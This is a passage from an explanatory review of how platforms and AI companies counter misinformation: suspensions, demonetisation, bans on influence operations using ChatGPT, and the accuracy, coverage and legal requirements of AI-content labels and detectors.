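Research on hate groups is more favourable to suspension. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites an internal Facebook study which found that a mass removal reduced the spread of hateful content to specific audiences. Reddit's bans on racist communities also limited such content. But hate groups may depend more on their leaders and meeting places than false claims do, since anyone can repeat a claim.

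Other accounts on the same platform may also take the place of suspended ones. Broniatowski and colleagues collected more than 400 million tweets about Covid vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. They used earlier trends to forecast each community's share of the tweets.

After 8 January 2021, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community around Trump's account were 86% below the forecast. From March 2021, when Twitter introduced a rule that suspended accounts after five strikes for medical misinformation, the odds were still 64% below it. Over that second period, however, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times the forecast for right-wing commentators. Tweets from all three communities also gained more retweets per follower and linked to less reliable websites.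 The researchers argue that Twitter's design made it easy for users to find new sources quickly, because any user can retweet any other.

Broniatowski and colleagues present these results as associations. The figures are shares of all vaccine tweets, so they can rise because other people stop discussing vaccines. The researchers think an outside event is unlikely to explain the results, since it would have had to coincide with Twitter's measures, affect mainly one side and last a long time. But the vaccine rollout and the arguments over mandates come close to meeting those conditions. The study is good evidence that suspensions did not stop vaccine scepticism from growing on Twitter, but much weaker evidence that they made it grow.

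It also conflicts less with the study by McCabe and colleagues than it first appears. Both studies found that activity fell among the accounts Twitter targeted. McCabe and colleagues counted misinformation on all subjects, and their data ended in February 2021, so they could not have seen other accounts take over during the next two years.

### Facebook's removal of anti-vaccine content

Facebook began removing anti-vaccine posts, pages and groups in late 2020. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) analysed about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups and compared what happened with a forecast based on earlier trends.

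| | Posts, compared with forecast | Engagement, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −37% |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −63% | +52% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −26% | −13% |

Anti-vaccine groups had 37% of the forecast number of posts but 152% of the forecast engagement, so each remaining post drew roughly four times as much engagement as expected. Engagement with anti-vaccine pages was below forecast on average but returned to the forecast range several times during 2021.

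The researchers attribute this recovery to the way Facebook connects people. Administrators of anti-vaccine pages linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one page could easily find another. The proportion of such links fell by 54% on average after the policy began, but returned to the forecast level by June 2021. Administrators could also post the same material to several groups at once, and Facebook's ranking promoted the posts that drew the most approving reactions.

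Engagement may still have been lower than it would have been without the removals. The forecasts were based on data from before anyone could get a Covid vaccine, and public interest then grew enormously. Engagement with pro-vaccine groups also rose above its forecast in the autumn of 2021. The same problem affects the finding that the share of posts on anti-vaccine pages about alleged deaths and severe side effects was 314% above forecast. The increase beyond that of the matching topic on pro-vaccine pages was only 16%.

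Facebook removed posts and whole accounts at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. It does show that the number of posts removed doesn't reliably indicate how much attention the remaining posts get.

### Networks of fake accounts

A platform may also suspend accounts because their owners lie about who they are. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for this reason. Together, the networks reached at least 37 million adult US users on Facebook and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, while eight each reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook.

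The largest network belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm that used fake profiles to pose as ordinary Americans. Its accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users directly, and reshares by people outside the network brought the total to 13.4 million. This tenfold increase resembles the one in the worked example with an R of 0.9, although it is measured in people instead of views.

Suspending such a network early would prevent both direct views and reshares, but Meta discovered some of the 49 networks only after the election. Suspension also leaves the resharers on the platform. Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw the networks' posts reshared them, but Appel and colleagues argue that removing networks may not be enough unless platforms also address why these users share.

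The effect on beliefs is unknown. Appel and colleagues compared the beliefs of people who had and had not seen posts from two of the networks, but could not rule out that the groups already differed in other ways. The networks deceived people about who was posting, but not everything they posted was false. Material from the networks made up an average of 0.3% of the political content viewed on Facebook in the weeks before the election by study participants who saw any of it.

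### Cutting off income

Of the 49 networks, 36 were mainly trying to make money, so cutting off their income might discourage them without a suspension. Meta can stop paying repeat offenders, but it seems to do so inconsistently.

What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that the Bosnian organisation Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 51 (18%) had at some point belonged to a Facebook programme that pays for content. Meta invited nine pages to join its new invitation-only programme, including one with 464 fact-checks. Some pages received up to 30 "false" ratings while Meta was still paying them or allowing them to earn.

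Of the accounts that lost access to payments, 84% got it back, and more than half of the restrictions ended within a month. At most 51 accounts could have lost access, so the 84% is based on a small group. Raskrinkavanje was only one of the fact-checkers whose ratings Meta might use, and Meta may have cancelled some ratings or let them expire. The other 239 pages had no record of joining a programme, perhaps because Meta turned them down or they never applied.

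These results are evidence of weak enforcement, but they can't show whether losing income makes a page post fewer falsehoods. The incentive may be small for most pages. According to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, which averages about $185 each. A few accounts probably earn far more than that and have much more to lose.

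The sanction also doesn't affect income that comes from sources other than Meta. The profit-seeking networks in the 2020 study usually tried to draw people to outside websites, where the operators earned money from visitors' clicks. These operators lose income only if the platform limits their links or removes their accounts.

### When an AI company suspends a user

AI companies also suspend users, including people who use an assistant to write propaganda. Suspending them does not stop the assistant from giving false answers to other users.

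In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to two covert campaigns, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. The first campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators, who appeared to be in Russia, ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and seem to have produced much of the centre's published material without AI.

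The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, had published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

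### What a ban leaves in place

Suspending someone from a social media platform cuts them off from their audience there. ChatGPT users have no followers on ChatGPT, so a ban takes away a writing tool but not their audience elsewhere. Their posts on X stay up unless X removes them, and an article by a fake journalist stays online unless its publisher takes it down.

In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* (2024), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped influence operations produce more text and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution. If he is right, taking AI away from a campaign will often make little difference to how many people it reaches.

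A banned user can also come back. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the return of STORM-2035, a campaign with likely links to Iran that the company had first banned in August 2024. A new ChatGPT account works as well as the old one immediately, because it doesn't have to build up a following as a new social media account does.

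The returning operators used ChatGPT only for posts on X, while the original accounts had also produced material for Instagram and websites. The ban may have reduced the campaign, but OpenAI thought the operators were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate, so some of that work may have moved to where OpenAI couldn't see it.

Operators can switch to another company's assistant too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the group behind a campaign OpenAI disrupted in 2024 was linked to a campaign that Anthropic, which makes Claude, disrupted in 2025. Companies can share information about such groups, but when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company is monitoring its use and there is no account to suspend.

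### What an AI company can see

A platform sees what people post and how many others view it, while an AI company sees drafts, instructions and other work that never appears in public. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, that the Russian operators in the October case used ChatGPT to update their bosses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly for these internal reports.

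Such reports can connect websites and accounts that seem unrelated from outside. Investigators still have to check the reports against public evidence, because people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their success.

In an earlier case, a few prompts exposed a larger campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts whose writers had told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian speakers. The posts led investigators to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

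OpenAI could not suspend the website, but it could share its findings. Sharing them may do more good than the ban, because platforms can then suspend the campaign's accounts and editors can check their contributors. A ban also hinders investigators, because the company can no longer watch an operator who moves to a rival's model or a downloaded one.

### Why the number of bans says little

OpenAI rates many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign has spread.

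| Campaign | Use of ChatGPT | Signs of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, June 2025 | Short posts for X | Typically 150–350 views and no likes or shares | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting the institute | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Social Research Center, October 2026 | Mostly internal reports, with some fake documents and scripts | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

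The rating for the Social Research Center comes from Bot Mutiny, which reports that the campaign was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level. People did much of the campaign's work without AI. The ratings describe how far each campaign had spread before the ban, so a high rating doesn't mean the ban prevented much harm.

A count of banned accounts is even less informative. It weights an account nobody read the same as one behind a widely believed forgery, and it goes up again when a banned operator opens a replacement that is also banned. An increase could mean that abuse is growing or that the company got better at finding it. Platforms' counts have the same weakness. Meta, for example, could have removed 46 of the 49 networks from 2020 and still missed the three that reached most people.

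To measure a ban's effect, researchers would need to compare changes in how much a campaign published and how many people it reached with changes in similar campaigns that kept their accounts. They would also have to check whether the operators had switched to another model, which is difficult because AI-written posts are hard to identify. An AI company could create a fair comparison by delaying some bans at random, but it would have to let campaigns it knew about continue in the meantime.

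## Labels on AI-generated content

An AI label on a post indicates how the content was made, but not whether its claims are true. Its value against misinformation depends on how often AI-generated content is false.

### How much there is

A growing minority of the falsehoods that fact-checkers find involve AI-generated content. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that it sends a monthly questionnaire to 55 fact-checking organisations. In October 2025, 210 of their 1,722 articles (12%) concerned AI-generated content (EDMO, 2025). By December, the share had risen to 16% (EDMO, 2026). These are shares of articles, so they partly reflect what fact-checkers choose to check.

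The share of suspected misinformation on X that is AI-generated depends on which posts researchers count. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined about 152,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes about an image or video. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Genuine material with a misleading caption was more common, at 60.2% of images and 75.6% of videos. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) included text-only posts, but only counted posts with a note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. Of those 82,076 posts, 7.3% contained AI-generated content.

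Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a sample that comes closer to what people see, because widely viewed posts counted for more. In October 2025, fact-checkers assessed posts on public-interest topics in four EU countries. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. Even perfect AI labels would therefore have missed about three-quarters of TikTok's misleading posts. About a quarter of the TikTok sample was misleading, so roughly 6% of it (0.25 × 0.24) was both misleading and AI-generated.

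Counts of all AI-made content, true or false, are much larger. The audit *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found it in a quarter of the videos in TikTok search results. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people generate at least 6.2 billion AI videos a year, many of which may never appear on a platform.

Much AI-generated content is harmless. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software to estimate that AI had written all or part of 9.1% of recent US newspaper articles, with higher rates for topics such as weather. Even among the misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, the AI-generated ones were more often about entertainment than the others were, and a language model rated them less believable and less harmful.

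### Declarations, records and detectors

A platform has three ways to learn that AI made a file. The simplest is for the creator to tick a box saying so when posting. In August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all offered this option. All except X required it for some realistic content, though Instagram's rule did not cover images. Creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. However, someone who wants to deceive people has no reason to tick the box.

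Creators may also disagree about what they have to declare. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes a TikTok definition that covers anything AI has modified, while Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI.

The second way relies on a mark that the AI tool leaves in the file. A provenance record is attached data that states where the file came from and whether AI made or edited it. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, is one widely used format. A watermark is part of the image or sound itself, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that software can read, such as Google's SynthID. A valid mark is good evidence that AI made the file, but a file without one may still be AI-made.

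The third way is a detector, a program that looks for signs of AI generation in the content. It can assess a file with no record, but its answer is only an estimate. YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its detector, but not one based on a more reliable signal.

### From generator to feed

In a test that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They then posted the video to eight platforms. None of them kept the record on the video or let users see it, and only YouTube displayed any indication of the video's origin.

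A tool may create a file without the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated files with ten popular tools, and those from Luma had only a visible watermark. A creator can also remove the record before uploading the file.

A platform may check uploaded files for a different kind of record from the one they carry. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta AI marked its images with a standard photo metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

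The platform then often deletes the record when it processes the file for display. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found most of the original signals gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. If someone downloads such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has fewer signals that it is AI-generated. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

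Finally, a platform may identify the file correctly but still put the label where few people will look. On Instagram, 40% of AI labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. On YouTube, the figure was 18%.

### How often platforms label test uploads

Auditors can measure how often platforms label AI content by posting files they know are AI-generated. In late 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third (*Tech platforms fail to label AI content*). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own test with 17 files in September 2026.

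| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The September results look better, especially for Instagram, but the second test was small and used different AI generators from the first, which made a large difference. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, while only one of the seven uploads from Kling, a Chinese video generator, got a label. Fifteen of the 17 files carried signals that freely available tools could detect, so in most cases where a label was missing, the platform had failed to use available evidence.

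These tests cover the easy case, because the auditors left the records intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, but the rate is still well below the 61% for test uploads. Part of the gap is probably due to creators removing the records. The researchers may have missed the most convincing deepfakes, since they counted only posts with clear signs of generation.

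### Why an accurate detector still mislabels many posts

A detector could fill the gaps that missing records leave, but most posts are not AI-made, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong labels. Take a million posts, of which 10% are AI-made, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

correct labels = 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000

false labels = 900,000 × 0.02 = 18,000.

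If 10% of a million posts were AI-made, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly labeled 2% of the other posts would produce 90,000 correct labels and 18,000 false ones. One label in six would be wrong, and 10,000 AI-made posts would have no label. If only 1% of the posts were AI-made, the same detector would produce 9,000 correct labels and 19,800 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its labels would be wrong.

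Detectors did much worse than this on actual social media posts. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate, caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. In the million-post example, those rates would produce 55,000 correct labels and about 135,500 false ones.

Detection also got harder as generators improved. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The programs were tested without further training. A platform's own system may do better because it can be updated and can use information about the account.

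People make similar mistakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined 285 posts in a Reddit forum where users guess whether content is real. The group missed 24 of 119 AI-made posts and called 55 of 166 real ones AI. Wrongly labeling a genuine video as AI-generated can do damage, for example by giving a politician grounds to dismiss it.

### What labels do to belief

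The label "AI-generated" describes how someone made a post, while "misleading" is a judgment about its claim. A video of an AI-generated doctor giving sound advice should be labeled only "AI-generated", and genuine war footage with the wrong date should be labeled only "misleading". A viewer who reads "AI-generated" as a warning will doubt the doctor's advice and may find nothing wrong with the footage.

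The research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review suggests that labels help people recognise AI-made content and can help counter misinformation, but can also reduce belief in true claims that use AI-generated material and increase belief in misleading AI content without a label. People are also unsure what the labels mean. In one of the reviewed studies, Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfake videos still influenced people despite warnings. Other studies found that labels can reduce engagement, which gives creators a reason not to declare their use of AI.

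Greater trust in unlabelled content matters more when few items are labelled. If all deepfakes get equal numbers of views, a third are labelled, and each label lowers belief by 10 percentage points, then average belief across all deepfakes falls by 3.3 points. That fall would be cancelled if belief in the unlabelled two-thirds rose by only 5 points.

*From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of the harm that errors do. It reports an experiment with 1,004 Americans that tested warnings about misinformation, not AI labels. Each participant saw 18 posts, half of them false, in a simulated version of TikTok, Telegram or X. Some saw no intervention, and others saw one of five, including fact-checks, community notes and "indicators", which list the suspicious features of a post. The intervention was always right for some participants, but for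 others it missed three of the nine false posts and wrongly flagged two of the nine true ones.

Error-free fact-checks and indicators led people to rate false posts as significantly less accurate, and error-free community notes had a weaker effect. None of the interventions had a significant effect when they contained errors, and none significantly reduced people's willingness to share false posts, even without errors.

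Loss of trust is one explanation, but part of the decline is arithmetic. If a third of the false posts have no warning, the average effect on false posts falls by a third even if people trust the remaining warnings as much as before. The experiment also had only about 33 people for each combination of platform, intervention and error condition, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It is therefore good evidence that errors make warnings less effective, but not that imperfect warnings are useless. Hartwig and colleagues note that their error rates were higher than those of promising misinformation detectors, but the rates were not unusually high for AI-image detectors. All six that Chrysidis and colleagues tested missed at least 30% of AI images and wrongly flagged at least 15% of real ones.

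### What the law requires

The EU has separate rules for the companies that make AI tools, the people who use them and the platforms that carry the results. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must put machine-readable marks in the output of their generative systems, and professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Article 50 still applied from 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

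The disclosure rule exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of social media users. Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to areas such as elections and public health. The act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, but it doesn't make labels compulsory or specify how they should look.

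California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August (California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*). The act requires companies that make generative AI systems to mark their output and offer a free tool for checking it. A further amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. It removed the exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

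From 1 January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect provenance data, show users whether AI made or altered the content, and let them inspect the provenance data (Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*). These requirements could still change, because in August 2026 the State Assembly was considering AB 2713, a bill that would rework them (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

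China also requires marking and disclosure, under measures that its internet regulator issued in 2025.

These laws could fix many of the failures in the upload tests, where platforms overlooked or deleted existing records. They will do less to prevent deliberate deception, because a propagandist can remove the record or use a tool that never adds one.

### Which older measures cope with volume

AI makes posts easier to make but doesn't give people more time to look at them. If a user sees 250 posts a day, a tenfold increase in AI videos means more posts compete for those 250 places, and the ranking system determines which ones the user sees. The increase is a bigger problem for anyone who has to judge every post than it is for users.

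| Measure | Work for each new post | Main weakness when posts are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks and community notes | Research, and for notes, ratings | People can cover a smaller share of posts |
| AI labels based on records | Automatic | Deceptive posts often lack records |
| AI labels based on detectors | Automatic | False labels increase with the number of posts |
| Accuracy prompts | None | The effect is small and may fade |
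| Share screens and forwarding caps | Little or none | Recommended posts can spread without shares |
| Downranking a source | None once the penalty applies | Operators can open new accounts |
| Suspension or loss of income | None once the penalty applies | Operators can open new accounts |

Fact-checkers who can assess 100 posts a day can cover 10% of 1,000 false posts but only 1% of 10,000. Community notes have the same limit because ratings are scarce. In the data from Chrysidis and colleagues, raters were more likely to reach a verdict on AI-generated videos than on other misleading videos, perhaps because signs of AI are easier to agree on. But the median first note took 11.3 hours to arrive on an AI-generated video and 9.1 hours on a video with a misleading caption.

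Measures that slow sharing can be applied to any number of posts, but they may suit AI-made posts less well than other falsehoods. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes and fewer reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones. They were also overrepresented in the most popular 1% of posts, by a factor of 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. Popular posts are more likely to attract a note, so these figures may not hold for AI content in general. If they do, a ranking system that promotes posts with many likes could give an AI-made post a large audience that a screen shown before sharing would barely reduce.

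Penalising accounts saves the most work. If an account posts 50 AI-generated videos a day, judging each one would take 1,500 verdicts a month, while a rule like Facebook's would downrank everything the account posts after two verdicts. Such accounts seem to be common. In the 2025 audit of search results, accounts that specialised in automated AI content produced over 80% of the AI imagery on TikTok, though only a little over 15% on Instagram.

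An operator can spread the 50 videos over 50 accounts so that none collects two strikes. Drolsbach and colleagues found that misleading AI posts already come more often from newer accounts with fewer followers. On a feed that recommends strangers' posts, a replacement account can find an audience without rebuilding a following. Account penalties will therefore work better if platforms also limit how widely they recommend new accounts that post at high volume, which none of these studies tested.

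Platforms have begun to limit the reach of AI-generated content and terminate some accounts that post it. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026, and LinkedIn now recommends low-quality AI posts less. In August, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. YouTube's AI labels, by contrast, don't affect a video's recommendations or income (The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*).

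Snapchat's rule is easy to apply in bulk, but it treats an accurate animation like a fabricated news clip and doesn't cover genuine footage with a false caption. Penalizing accounts for repeated falsehoods, whether or not they use AI, targets misinformation more precisely. Someone still has to establish the first few falsehoods, so fact-checkers with limited time would do more good by checking several posts from one prolific account than the same number of unrelated posts.
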